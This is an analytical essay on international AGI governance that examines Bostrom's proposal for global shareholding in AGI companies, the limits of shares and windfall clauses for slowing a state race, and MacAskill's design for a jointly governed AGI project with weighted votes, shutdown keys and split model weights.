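In the race models, a state fears its rival's safe win because it expects to get nothing from it. If it owned part of the rival's project, it would lose less by coming second and might take fewer risks to come first. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes letting the whole world invest in the companies that develop AGI. He offers the idea tentatively, for comparison with a national "Manhattan Project" or a new international body.

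### The open global investment model

In this model, one or more companies develop AGI under a host government's rules, and people and governments everywhere can buy shares. Bostrom describes one version in detail, with a single American company that he calls AGI Corp. Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of America's rivals, can invest, perhaps up to a limit for each country (he uses 20% only as an illustration).

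AGI Corp could sell several classes of shares. In Bostrom's example, every share entitles its holder to part of the profits, but a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares. Class B and C shares might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, with some Class C shares going to the founders.

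The host government could still regulate the company and stop it from releasing unsafe products, but it would pledge not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. Its leaders would repeat these pledges from time to time and ideally put them into laws and treaties.

Bostrom thinks the world is already fairly close to this model, and it came closer on 18 November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public. The sale raised $81.31 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (AsiaOne, *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering*, 2026). Anthropic also separates profits from votes. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have a normal claim on profits but no general vote, while the founders have a single share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The pledges are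 the main thing missing. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists its conflict with the Trump administration among the risks to investors.

A 20% stake in Anthropic would cost about $300 billion at that valuation. A state that had bought every share in the public offering would own only about 5% of the company. A state would also need to invest in several labs, since it can't know which will win. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026), three American companies might list during the year at more than $1 trillion each. At those valuations, a fifth of all three would cost over $600 billion, enough to pay for a $30-billion-a-year frontier programme for 20 years. But the state could later sell its shares, whereas it couldn't recover money spent on old training runs.

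Bostrom expects foreign shareholding to make the race less intense, mainly by giving rivals a peaceful way to profit from the first AGI. Their political and business leaders could invest too, and those who did would have a personal reason to oppose sabotaging the project. An American Manhattan Project would give rivals no share in the profits, so they would have stronger reasons to build their own AGI.

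But he claims only a small effect. He writes that under present conditions, shares are "certainly not enough to make U.S. rivals abandon their own AGI efforts", though they might make those efforts smaller or less urgent. He can imagine shares being decisive if everyone could see that racing was extremely dangerous, or if an American company was so far ahead that competing with it was plainly futile.

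Part of Bostrom's proposal could strengthen a state's drive to build its own programme. Governments might restrict competitors' access to advanced chips to help AGI Corp stay ahead. Bostrom suggests that Washington could offer shares with extra votes to countries that join in such restrictions. If Washington refused to let China buy chips and offered it shares instead, Beijing might see the shares as a consolation prize and the chip controls as proof that it needed its own programme.

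### What a stake does to the thresholds

Roussel and colleagues' threshold formulas can be applied to Bostrom's proposal, with invented figures for what a stake is worth, to illustrate roughly how much shares would reduce the urge to race. Bostrom doesn't estimate this effect, and Roussel and colleagues don't discuss shares.

For two equal rivals with the settings used earlier, the formulas reduce to *C* ≥ 2.59*W* − 1 for pausing when the rival pauses, and *C* ≥ 9.86*W* − 1 for pausing when the rival races. Here *W* is the winner's advantage and *C* is the loss from a catastrophe. When *W* is 1, these give the thresholds of 1.59 and 8.86.

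Suppose a state owns 20% of its rival's project and the stake really gives it 20% of everything the rival wins. It then gets 0.2 from the rival's safe win instead of nothing, so *W* falls to 0.8.

But a state can only share in the part of the prize that is money. Suppose money is 40% of the prize, the rest is military power, influence and standing, and the state thinks there is only an even chance that the host will let it collect. Its 20% stake is then worth 20% × 40% × 50%, or 4% of the prize, and *W* is 0.96.

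| What the state owns | *W* | Pauses beside a pausing rival if *C* is at least | Pauses beside a racing rival if *C* is at least | Trust needed at *C* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 79% |
| 20% of the whole prize | 0.8 | 1.07 | 6.89 | 54% |
| 20% of the money, at even odds | 0.96 | 1.49 | 8.47 | 74% |

The last column shows how sure a state must be that its rival will pause before pausing is the better choice. A 20% claim on the whole prize makes this threshold much lower. Two governments that each thought the other slightly more likely than not to pause could then both pause, whereas without shares they would both race. The more realistic stake hardly changes the threshold.

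A larger stake wouldn't solve the problem. A state with a *C* of 1 would need a claim on about 23% of the prize to pause if its rival also paused. If two-fifths of the prize is money and the state has a 50% chance of collecting it, owning the entire company would be worth only 20% of the prize.

Shares have more effect on a state that is well behind. When the leader has an 88% chance of winning an even contest, the laggard races against a pausing leader until *C* reaches 3.56. A claim on 20% of the whole prize lowers this threshold to 2.65, about twice the fall for an equal rival. The more realistic stake lowers it only to 3.38. This fits Bostrom's view that shares are most likely to persuade a country that has little hope of winning, though its withdrawal would also do least to slow the leader.

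A foreign stake also changes the host's incentives, because the host has sold part of what it would win. If foreigners own a fifth of its prize, a safe win is worth 0.8 to the host, and its thresholds fall to 1.27 and 7.09. If each state owned a fifth of the other's whole prize, each would get 0.8 from winning and 0.2 from losing. The thresholds for both would be 0.75 and 5.12, and the trust needed at *C* = 2 would be only 36%. Mutual shareholding therefore lowers the thresholds much more than a one-way stake does. But it would require Americans to own a large part of China's leading labs and to believe that Beijing would pay them.

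### Why a dividend can't replace security

Roussel and colleagues' *W* includes the benefits that spill over to the loser, the hostility between the states, and how quickly a win turns into military advantage. Shares in a foreign project increase the spillover benefits and may slightly reduce hostility, but they don't change how quickly a win turns into military advantage.

Shares in a foreign AI project can make both states richer, but they may not keep the shareholding state secure, because military security depends partly on relative strength. If one state gains a decisive advantage, the other can no longer resist it. Suppose the host's AI firm makes $10 trillion and a foreign state receives $2 trillion of it. The foreign state is far richer, but the host still has AI that could disable the foreign state's air defences. To regain its security, the foreign state would have to buy something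 that matches the host's AI, and the host might be the only seller.

Bostrom accepts that a host might restrict sales of its best AI because the technology has military uses, and that a country such as China might therefore build its own even if it held many shares and trusted the host to honour them. Better legal protection can make investors more likely to be paid, but it can't remove a country's fear of being denied the AI itself.

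Shares don't guarantee access to AI either. At the end of May 2026, funds owned by Singapore and Abu Dhabi invested in Anthropic. Two weeks later, the US government issued an order against the company's two best models, with no exception for citizens of the investing countries.

The money might also come too late. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's shareholders shouldn't expect dividends, so a foreign state would have to sell its shares to profit from them. If it waited until the company had built AGI, it would be selling under the laws of a host that had just become much more powerful. If it sold early, it could use the profits to fund its own programme, and nothing in Bostrom's proposal prevents this. Fortune (2026) puts Anthropic's value at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion little more than a year later, so a fund that bought shares in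 2025 could have made enough to buy a lot of chips.

Money would matter even less if the prize were very large. Bostrom observes that if AI brought astronomical wealth, even a tiny share could meet almost any material need. He compares owning 1,000 galaxies with owning ten solar systems. But people and governments also want to be ahead of others, and growth can't put everyone first. If AGI made every country rich, states would have less reason to compete over income, and more of any remaining rivalry would be about power.

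Shares suit a government that mainly wants revenue. A country that wanted a national AI company for its profits could buy an index of foreign ones instead and probably earn more, but the security and prestige motives would remain.

### A promise that weakens as the prize grows

James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence, asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when a settlement would leave both sides better off. He found two main reasons that apply even to rational leaders. States have secret information about their strength and an incentive to lie about it, and sometimes they can't make a believable promise to keep to a settlement that both would prefer. This second reason, the commitment problem, is worst when one side expects to become much stronger, because it will later be able to demand better terms and nobody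 will be able to hold it to the old ones.

A host that sells foreigners shares in its AGI project is promising not to seize them later. Suppose foreigners own 20% of the project, and seizing their shares would cost the host $1 trillion in lost investment, retaliation and lawsuits. If the project is worth $1.5 trillion, the host would gain $300 billion from the seizure, which is less than the cost, so it keeps its promise. The gain equals the cost when the project is worth $5 trillion. At $20 trillion, the host would gain $4 trillion, four times the cost.

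The host might also have less to lose by breaking the agreement. A host whose AI can run most of its economy needs less foreign capital, and one with a decisive strategic advantage needn't fear retaliation. The shares are therefore most likely to pay if AI turns out to be an ordinary, profitable industry, in which case states had little reason to race. The even odds in the table are optimistic if they are meant to apply to a world where the winner dominates.

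Russia lost the use of much safer foreign assets in 2022. After it invaded Ukraine, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, roughly the price of a fifth of Anthropic. Russia still legally owned the reserves, but in 2024 the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion, to be repaid from the earnings on them.

Chinese leaders have to consider a war over Taiwan, and they could lose their American shares on its first day, just when they most needed AI of their own. A government that doesn't plan to invade anyone may think its shares are safe. Investors can also take some comfort from what happened to the frozen Russian reserves. European governments argued for years about whether to use the reserves themselves, and in December 2025 they chose to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead. They worried about the law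 and about frightening other countries that keep money in Europe. So governments do take the consequences of breaking a promise to foreign investors seriously, at least when the sum is in the hundreds of billions.

The United States also limits what foreigners can own. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, can block a foreigner from taking control of an American company, and sometimes from buying a large minority stake. Bostrom describes how officials can cap foreign ownership of defence contractors and restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information. A frontier lab whose models can break into military networks might well face the same restrictions.

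The US government has also forced a foreign owner to sell. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance, the Chinese parent of the video app TikTok, to give up control of the app's American business or see it banned. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The law applies to companies in which owners from a "foreign adversary" country hold 20% or more, the same level as Bostrom's illustrative cap. Congress would probably be stricter about a Chinese stake in a company building superintelligence than about one in a video app.

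### Courts, treaties and powerful shareholders

Bostrom recognises that investors would need protection and thinks ordinary American property law would protect them best. The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires the government to follow due process and pay just compensation when it takes private property. Foreigners who own shares in American companies can sue under it.

He considers treaties weaker. If Congress passes a law that contradicts an earlier treaty, American courts apply the newer law, and some treaties have no effect in court until Congress passes further legislation. In 1868 the United States guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, but it seized them in 1876–77 after prospectors found gold there. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure illegal in 1980 and awarded $100 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land.

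This example weakens the case for relying on property law almost as much as the case for relying on treaties. The Sioux won compensation in an American court, but only after more than a century, and they were awarded money when they wanted land. A state that gave up its own AI programme in return for shares could also be compensated late and in a form it didn't want.

Bostrom lists other cases in which the American government overrode property rights. During the Depression it cancelled clauses that let creditors demand payment in gold, and the Supreme Court allowed this by five votes to four. Japanese Americans lost homes and businesses when the government interned them in the Second World War, and in 1988 Congress approved a payment of $20,000 to each survivor. Bostrom takes the rarity of such cases as a sign that property rights in the United States are strong, which is reasonable for normal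 times. But these exceptions came in a depression and a war, and a race to superintelligence would be closer to those conditions than to normal ones.

Just compensation also usually means the market price on the day the government takes the property. If Washington nationalised a lab shortly before the lab reached superintelligence, it could pay foreign shareholders that day's price and keep all the later gains. A court could uphold this as constitutional. A host government can also leave foreigners' shares intact but reduce their value, for example by taxing the company heavily, forcing it to supply the government at low prices or forbidding it to sell its best products. Courts treat much of this as ordinary regulation.

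Treaties would give investors from friendly countries some further protection, since breaking one damages relations with the other government as well as with its investors. Disputes could also go to arbitrators outside the United States. But the United States has no bilateral investment treaty with China, the country whose racing matters most, and such treaties commonly let a state put its essential security ahead of its obligations to investors.

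Bostrom relies heavily on the self-interest of powerful people. Mining companies that invest in unstable countries sometimes bring in prominent local families as partners, so that seizing the mine would hurt people the government listens to. Similarly, if American politicians and business leaders owned shares in AGI Corp, they would oppose a seizure that threatened their wealth.

This protects against nationalisation of the whole company, but much less against a seizure aimed only at foreigners. If foreigners own 20% and the government cancels their shares, an American who owned 1% now owns 1.25%. The American shareholders who were supposed to guard the foreigners' property would see their own stakes grow by a quarter. They might still object for fear of being next, but politicians could reassure them by limiting the seizure to citizens of a hostile country.

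Powerful shareholders didn't protect Anthropic in June 2026 either. Amazon was one of its largest investors, and now holds 14.6% of the company, according to Zinner. Amazon's chief executive told officials about the jailbreak that led up to the order against Fable 5. He may not have wanted or expected a shutdown, but the case suggests that a large investor has interests besides the share price, including good relations with its own government.

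Bostrom also suggests physical safeguards, such as data centres spread across several countries and keys that would let foreign governments shut down the project's machines. These would give outsiders power over the project, which a claim on its profits would not.

These protections would make it harder for a government to seize a profitable AI company in peacetime. Investors seem to think the risk is tolerable, since they paid a record sum for Anthropic's shares despite the warnings in its prospectus. But an investor can spread its money over hundreds of companies and accept some losses, whereas a state that shut down its own AI programme would be risking its independence on one promise.

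### States that own shares and still build

Several governments already own shares in American labs, so we can check whether they have stopped building at home. Abu Dhabi's technology fund, MGX, invested in Anthropic's Series G and Series H rounds, according to The National (2026). Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, co-led the Series H round in May 2026, and the state investor Temasek also took part (GIC, 2026). Fortune also lists Qatar's fund among Anthropic's backers. Saudi Arabia's state AI company, Humain, bought shares in xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

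| State | Shares in American labs | AI programme at home |
|---|---|---|
| **United Arab Emirates** | MGX: OpenAI (October 2024), Anthropic (February and May 2026) | Falcon open-weight models (from 2023); five-gigawatt campus (agreed May 2025) |
| **Qatar** | Qatar Investment Authority: Anthropic (September 2025) | Fanar, an Arabic model (December 2024); Qai, a state AI company (December 2025) |
| **Saudi Arabia** | Humain: $3 billion in xAI (February 2026) | Humain itself (founded May 2025), with the Arabic model ALLaM |
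| **Singapore** | GIC and Temasek: Anthropic (both in May 2026) | S$70 million programme for South-East Asian languages (December 2023) |

None of the four governments gave up its programme after buying shares. Qatar set up a state AI company three months after its fund invested in Anthropic. In Saudi Arabia, the company that bought the shares also builds the national models. These governments seem to treat foreign shares and domestic AI as parts of one plan, in which the shares bring profits and contacts while the domestic programme provides Arabic or Malay models, skilled jobs and some protection against losing access to foreign AI.

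For the Emirates, investing abroad may even help the programme at home. When Washington agreed to the Abu Dhabi campus, which depends on American chips, the Emirates promised in return to invest in American data centres at least as large as the campus.

But this is a weak test of Bostrom's idea. None of these states was about to build a frontier model that could compete with OpenAI's, so they had no race to leave. They might also have spent more at home without the shares. And their stakes are small. Anthropic's Series H raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so all its investors together bought less than 7% of Anthropic. GIC plans to keep its shares now that Anthropic is listed, according to EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026), but no fund is known to hold close to a fifth of the company.

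A real test of the proposal would need a state that could compete at the frontier and owned a large part of a rival's leading lab. China is the only obvious candidate, and American policy makes such a stake very unlikely. The example of the Gulf funds does rule out the most optimistic version of the proposal, in which a government with a modest stake no longer sees a need for its own AI.

### Sharing profits without selling shares

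A company can share its profits without having foreign owners. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out the idea of a windfall clause, under which an AI developer promises to give away part of any profits above a very large sum, such as 1% of the world's economic output. The promise costs little when the company makes it, because such profits are unlikely.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), by Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack, models a race in which competition tempts firms to deploy powerful AI before it is safe. The firms can agree beforehand that the winner will donate part of its profits to good causes, which gives each firm less to gain from deploying too early. In the model, firms benefit from joining the agreement in a wide range of situations, and they join more often when the competition is more dangerous. They rarely want to leave once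 they learn how capable their rivals are.

This is encouraging for companies, which mostly compete for money. States also fear being dominated, and a donation to global health wouldn't make a Chinese general feel safer about American superintelligence. The effect also depends on who gets the money. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the thresholds for equal rivals would fall only to 1.27 and 7.09 if the winner gave 20% of the whole prize to outsiders. Giving the same 20% to the loser would lower them as far as mutual shareholding does, because the loser would have less to fear and the winner would have less to gain. A windfall clause designed to slow a race between states should therefore pay the rival, though it would be much harder to persuade voters to accept that than to pay for vaccines.

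*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes between sharing the proceeds of AI, giving countries access to AI systems, and sharing the resources needed to build them, such as computing power. For a country that fears dependence, access would help more than a dividend, provided the host couldn't easily withdraw it. Computing power would help even more, but the country could use it to build the rival programme that the sharing was meant to make unnecessary.

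Unlike shares, windfall payments could go to a poor country that doesn't have $300 billion to invest. But they have the same weakness as shares when the prize is large, because the company's host government could forbid the payments or take the money for itself. Unlike shareholders, the recipients wouldn't own property that they could defend in court.

### Objections from Bostrom's readers

On the discussion site LessWrong, a reader of Bostrom's paper objected that the proposal would reward founders and early investors for increasing everyone's risk. He had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because he thought another AI lab would make a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replied that the founders and investors had followed the existing rules, and that society should be slow to confiscate their gains afterwards. Governments could still tax enormous fortunes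 at higher rates, as long as those rates stayed well below 100%.

That flexibility is a problem for foreign states. A tax that looks like fair redistribution to American voters may look like expropriation to the Chinese government, especially since the host collects most of the revenue. Bostrom notes that countries might prefer a jointly owned international body because its profits wouldn't be subject to American tax.

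He answers the general charge of unfairness better by pointing out that if the United States nationalised AGI, 95.8% of the world's people would own none of it. He compares national ownership with shareholding using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, while the world's shareholdings score perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The comparison makes his proposal look somewhat more equal than it is, because founders and early investors own a far larger share of the AI labs than of the stock market as a whole. But it does show that national ownership isn't automatically fairer to foreigners.

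Another reader pointed out that Chinese law gives investors much weaker protection. Bostrom answered that this makes a Chinese version of his model less likely but no less desirable. The difference in law matters a lot for the race because mutual shareholding lowers the thresholds far more than a one-way stake, and it isn't possible if Americans can't trust Chinese courts and China can't trust the US government.

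A company's insiders could also cheat its shareholders without the government's help. One commenter worried that the people who build a superintelligence might design it to favour themselves over the other owners. Bostrom replied that officials and university heads also abuse their positions, so the risk counts against his model only if companies are worse. But a foreign government deciding whether to give up its own programme would compare AGI Corp with a project it controlled itself, rather than with other institutions in general.

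The most serious criticism for anyone who wants to slow the race came up in the argument about investing in Anthropic. A reader warned that people who own part of a leading lab lose money if they campaign for rules that would reduce its value. The same would be true of states. A government with $300 billion in AI shares would have a new reason to oppose a long moratorium, which, unlike the pause in Roussel and colleagues' model, would postpone or end the profits. Bostrom accepts that his model is the wrong choice for people who want to stop AGI altogether. Another commenter suggested that governments buy only from existing shareholders, so that their money wouldn't go to the labs and speed up development. That would solve part of the problem, but governments would still own shares that a moratorium could make almost worthless.

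## Would votes in a shared project do more?

Unlike a share of the profits, a vote gives a state a say in what to build, who may use it and what the AI is allowed to do. That could calm fears that money can't calm, as long as the vote can change the result and the host government respects it.

A government that fears domination would want to use its votes to stop the winner from training an AI loyal to one country, while one that fears being cut off would want to use them to block an order like Washington's in June 2026. Votes do little for a state that mainly wants revenue, although a founder's seat on the board would give it some of the standing that other states seek from a national model.

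### MacAskill's design

William MacAskill sets out a project of this kind in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models it on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, and expects many of his details to be wrong. Five of the nine founding states would be the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Each founder would pay for its share of the equity and have votes in proportion to that share.

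| Who holds the equity | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| For sale to other states, companies and individuals | 23% |

The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs three to ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside it. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ computing operations, which a member could exceed if the project approved and inspectors confirmed that the new model couldn't automate much of AI research. South Korea could therefore keep training Korean-language models, but it would give up the option of building superintelligence on its own.

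Forethought gives two reasons for fixed, weighted votes. If every country had one vote, each of about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country could seize control after AGI by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.

### Who can decide what

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the vote, would win every one of them even if all the other members voted together against it.

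The Banzhaf index measures this gap between votes and power. It counts how often each member is critical across every combination of members, meaning that a winning combination would lose without it. A member's index is its share of the total count. Under simple majority, the United States is critical in every winning combination and no other member is critical in any, so its index is 100%.

Luxembourg was once in the same position as those other members. In the early Council of the European Economic Community, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other members' votes added up to 11, which was impossible because each had an even number. According to *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025), Brams and Affuso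 probably gave the first academic demonstration of this, in 1976.

MacAskill's plan gives the other founders power over major decisions. These include which company builds the AGI, limits on the values it is trained to follow, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and changes to the treaty. Each would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Any four founders could therefore block a major decision, and the United States could block one alone, because the others' 48% falls short of two-thirds.

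Suppose the United States already has two-thirds of the votes, as it might in the project's early days. A major decision then needs the United States and at least five of the other eight founders. The United States is critical in all 93 such combinations, and each of the other founders is critical in 35. The American index is 93/373, or 25%, and each ally's is about 9%. The founders' test raises the eight allies' combined index from zero to 75%.

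That figure overstates their power because the index treats every combination of votes as equally likely. If Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand always sided with Washington, it would need the support of only one of the four chip-supplying states. Each of those four would then have an index of about 5%, and they could block a decision only if they all refused to support it.

In *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, Petróczy (2025) finds that the voting power of International Monetary Fund members would match their vote shares most closely if decisions needed 58% or 59% of the votes. Earlier researchers proposed that the Fund require a double majority, of both member states and weighted votes, much like MacAskill's test. Both ideas show that a state should care about the voting rule as well as its number of votes.

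### A gap in the draft treaty

The draft treaty in the appendix to MacAskill's note leaves out the founders' test and requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision. Companies can buy equity but get no votes, and the draft doesn't specify whether their shares still count towards the total. If those shares are excluded, the American share of the vote rises.

| Shares that count | Total | American share of the votes |
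|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52% |
| All except 11.5 points held by companies | 88.5 | 59% |
| All except 22 points held by companies | 78 | 66.7% |
| All except the 23 points for sale, before anyone buys them | 77 | 67.5% |
| Only the founders' | 67 | 78% |

The last row matters because the reserved 10% may carry no votes either. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit that members receive and non-members in good standing do not. If so, the United States would reach two-thirds of the votes once companies held 12 of the 23 percentage points for sale.

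The United States could therefore start with full control of the major decisions. It could choose the company, set limits on the AI's values and amend the treaty before any other state had bought a share. Restoring the founders' test would solve this, as would counting unsold and company-held shares in the total, which would keep the American share at 52%. With the second fix, though, the United States could still get the other 14.7 percentage points it needed from friendly states that had bought shares, without winning over a single founder.

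For a country that fears being cut off, a more important omission is that the list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model but not when to withdraw one. Washington could argue that a withdrawal was an ordinary decision and approve it alone. To protect itself against another June 2026, an ally would need the treaty to add withdrawals to the list and the United States to exempt the project from US export controls.

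### What would back the votes

The race model used earlier for shares gives a rough idea of what a vote might be worth. Suppose again that power and standing make up 60% of the prize. Suppose also that a vote would secure a state half the benefit of that part if the host respected it, and that there is an even chance the host would. The vote is then worth 60% × 50% × 50%, or 15% of the prize, and the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.85. With a catastrophe cost of 2, a state with a vote would pause if it were at least 60% sure that its rival would too. A state with the realistic 20% shareholding would need to be 74% sure, and a state with neither a vote nor a share would need to be 79% sure.

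These inputs are invented, but they show how much the vote's value depends on whether the host respects it. If there is only a 10% chance that the host does, the vote is worth 3% of the prize, slightly less than the shares. The eight allies are also not the equal rivals that the model describes. MacAskill therefore adds physical safeguards to make it harder for Washington to ignore the other founders.

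**Data centres in several countries.** Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. If Washington seized its half, the allies could keep theirs running or shut it down. An ally with the latest model on its own soil would be much safer from a cut-off than a customer is now. As a punishment, though, losing the allies' half might set the United States back by only a year or so at the current pace of construction, unless Dutch and Japanese suppliers also stopped selling it chipmaking equipment. Bostrom also suggests that other governments could, as a last resort, seize the data centres on their territory if the United States broke its promises, but a government that wanted to break its own promises could seize them just as easily.

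**Shutdown keys.** The leaders of all nine founding states would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the switches worked by sending a command, the host could defeat them by unplugging a cable. Licences that expire are harder to get round, because the chips stop unless they keep receiving fresh permission. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks such permissions. For example, the second processor could block the chip if three months passed without an update. A separate tamper-detection system would wipe the device's secret keys if anyone tried to open the case.

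If capability doubled every month, a host that broke the agreement just after renewing its three-month licences could make its AI eight times as capable before they expired. Licences that lasted a day would prevent this, but a failed network or a successful hacker could then stop every service that relied on the project.

MacAskill doesn't specify how many leaders would have to use their switches together. Suppose each of the nine has a 5% chance in any year of trying to shut the project down for a bad reason, such as a false alarm, blackmail or a coup, and that these chances are independent. If any one leader can shut it down, there is a 37% chance of a wrongful shutdown each year. If three must act together, the chance is below 1%, and a defecting United States would still have to stop at least six of its eight partners from acting. If six must act together, it would have to stop only three.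 Requiring three looks like a better balance between preventing wrongful shutdowns and holding the United States in check, though a common threat could frighten several leaders at once and make a wrongful shutdown more likely than this estimate.

Leaders might also hesitate to turn off an AI that ran their hospitals and power grids, and the US government would know that. MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. In the notes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he offers a milder version that Lukas Finnveden suggested, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. No single government could then threaten to shut down the whole project, but the United States could keep using its own chips.

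**Split model weights.** The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing for this. If the secret were the number 7 and any two of three states should be able to recover it, the project could take the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and give the states one point each, (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. One point isn't enough, because a line through it could cross the axis at any value. To require six of nine founders, the project would replace the line with a curve that takes six points to determine.

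This protects a model in storage much better than one in use. The machines have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and half of those machines are in the United States. The US government could wait for the founders to approve a deployment and then copy the weights.

One way round this is to split a model so that each party runs only its own part. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists using this for shared control as an unsolved problem and reports little earlier work on it. Sealed chips could also keep the weights encrypted except inside the case. Petrie and colleagues were confident in 2025 that some version of their chips was feasible, but warned that early ones might have to compromise on security.

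States would also have to trust whoever made the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival blocs each supply a processor for the same device, which would lock if the two disagreed. They also suggest that inspectors take apart about one device in a thousand. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of them. If it had tampered with 100, the chance would be about 10%, and a state might need only one tampered device to steal a model.

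Their most worrying scenario is a state that secretly learns how to defeat the locks on a large number of chips. If updates need every state's signature, that state can refuse to sign the repair, leaving the safeguards binding on everyone but itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends preparing detailed responses to weight theft, military threats and attempts to seize power from inside. In a shared project, nine governments would have to agree on those responses beforehand, including what to do if one of them was responsible.

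### Bringing in the United States and its allies

In MacAskill's plan, a small group of democracies would first agree on terms among themselves and then negotiate with Washington. They could offer money, researchers and priority access to chips, and promise not to sell the most advanced chips to anyone else.

The offer of money may be less attractive than it looks, because training runs may cost far less than MacAskill expects. He expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If states in good standing paid nothing for their 10%, the United States would cover about $580 billion of that and the other founders about $170 billion. But if costs kept growing at Epoch AI's long-run rate of 2.4 times a year, a $500 million run in 2026 would cost only about $17 billion in 2030, which American companies could pay themselves. They would find it harder to replace secure supplies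 of chips and chipmaking machines.

The allies could also make threats. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, or supply China instead. Governments could ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, or close their markets to American AI. The most extreme options MacAskill mentions are cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. It is hard to imagine Canada or Japan making such threats against the country that protects them, but he argues that governments might behave very differently if they thought AGI was close and feared losing all their power.

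A less violent threat is to build an "Airbus for AGI". France, Germany, Spain and Britain created Airbus partly because they didn't want an American monopoly in airliners, and Airbus now has most of the market. The eight allied founders have a combined GDP of roughly $20 trillion, so a $30 billion frontier programme would cost them about 0.15% of that. Time is a larger obstacle than money. Airbus began in 1970 and didn't deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. MacAskill himself thinks the threat would work better if AGI were still a long way off.

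This approach could also increase the number of frontier programmes before it reduced them. To make their threat credible, the allies would have to buy chips and hire researchers, so if the talks failed they would have a programme ready to race. If the talks succeeded, they would stop frontier training and gradually lose the threat that had won them their votes. The United States could then demand better terms. Allies that expected this might keep their research teams together under the treaty's exception for approved models.

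MacAskill thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little. The core idea in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give other countries influence over only a few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. An American president could sign such a deal more easily, but allies would still have reason to fear every decision left to Washington.

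### What outsiders would get

A country could stay outside the project and still be in good standing if it showed that it hadn't trained a model above the limit without permission, and refrained from cyberattacks and other aggression against members. In return it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would cut all AI-related trade with countries that refused these conditions.

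Half of the reserved equity would be split equally between countries and half by population. India, with about 18% of the world's people, would get roughly 0.9% of the project, or $9 billion for every $1 trillion of profit. That is about $6 per person. On the same profit, Iceland would get about $260 million, or more than $600 per person, mostly because of the equal split.

This could be a good bargain for a country like India, which wants assured access more than a frontier programme. But the members would decide who was in good standing, and under the draft treaty's voting rule the United States might be able to decide alone. An outsider's access might then depend on Washington almost as much as it does today.

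Aarne and Petrie distinguish between a promise to respect other states' sovereignty and a promise to preserve the balance of power. Leading states would much rather promise to respect sovereignty, since they could then keep their technological lead. States that are behind may not accept this, because a leader can promise not to build a known weapon but can't rule out one that nobody has thought of. By the time such a weapon appears, lagging states may be too weak to renegotiate, so they have reason to demand votes, access to models or limits on computing power while they can still bargain.

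### Slow decisions, leaks and a rival bloc

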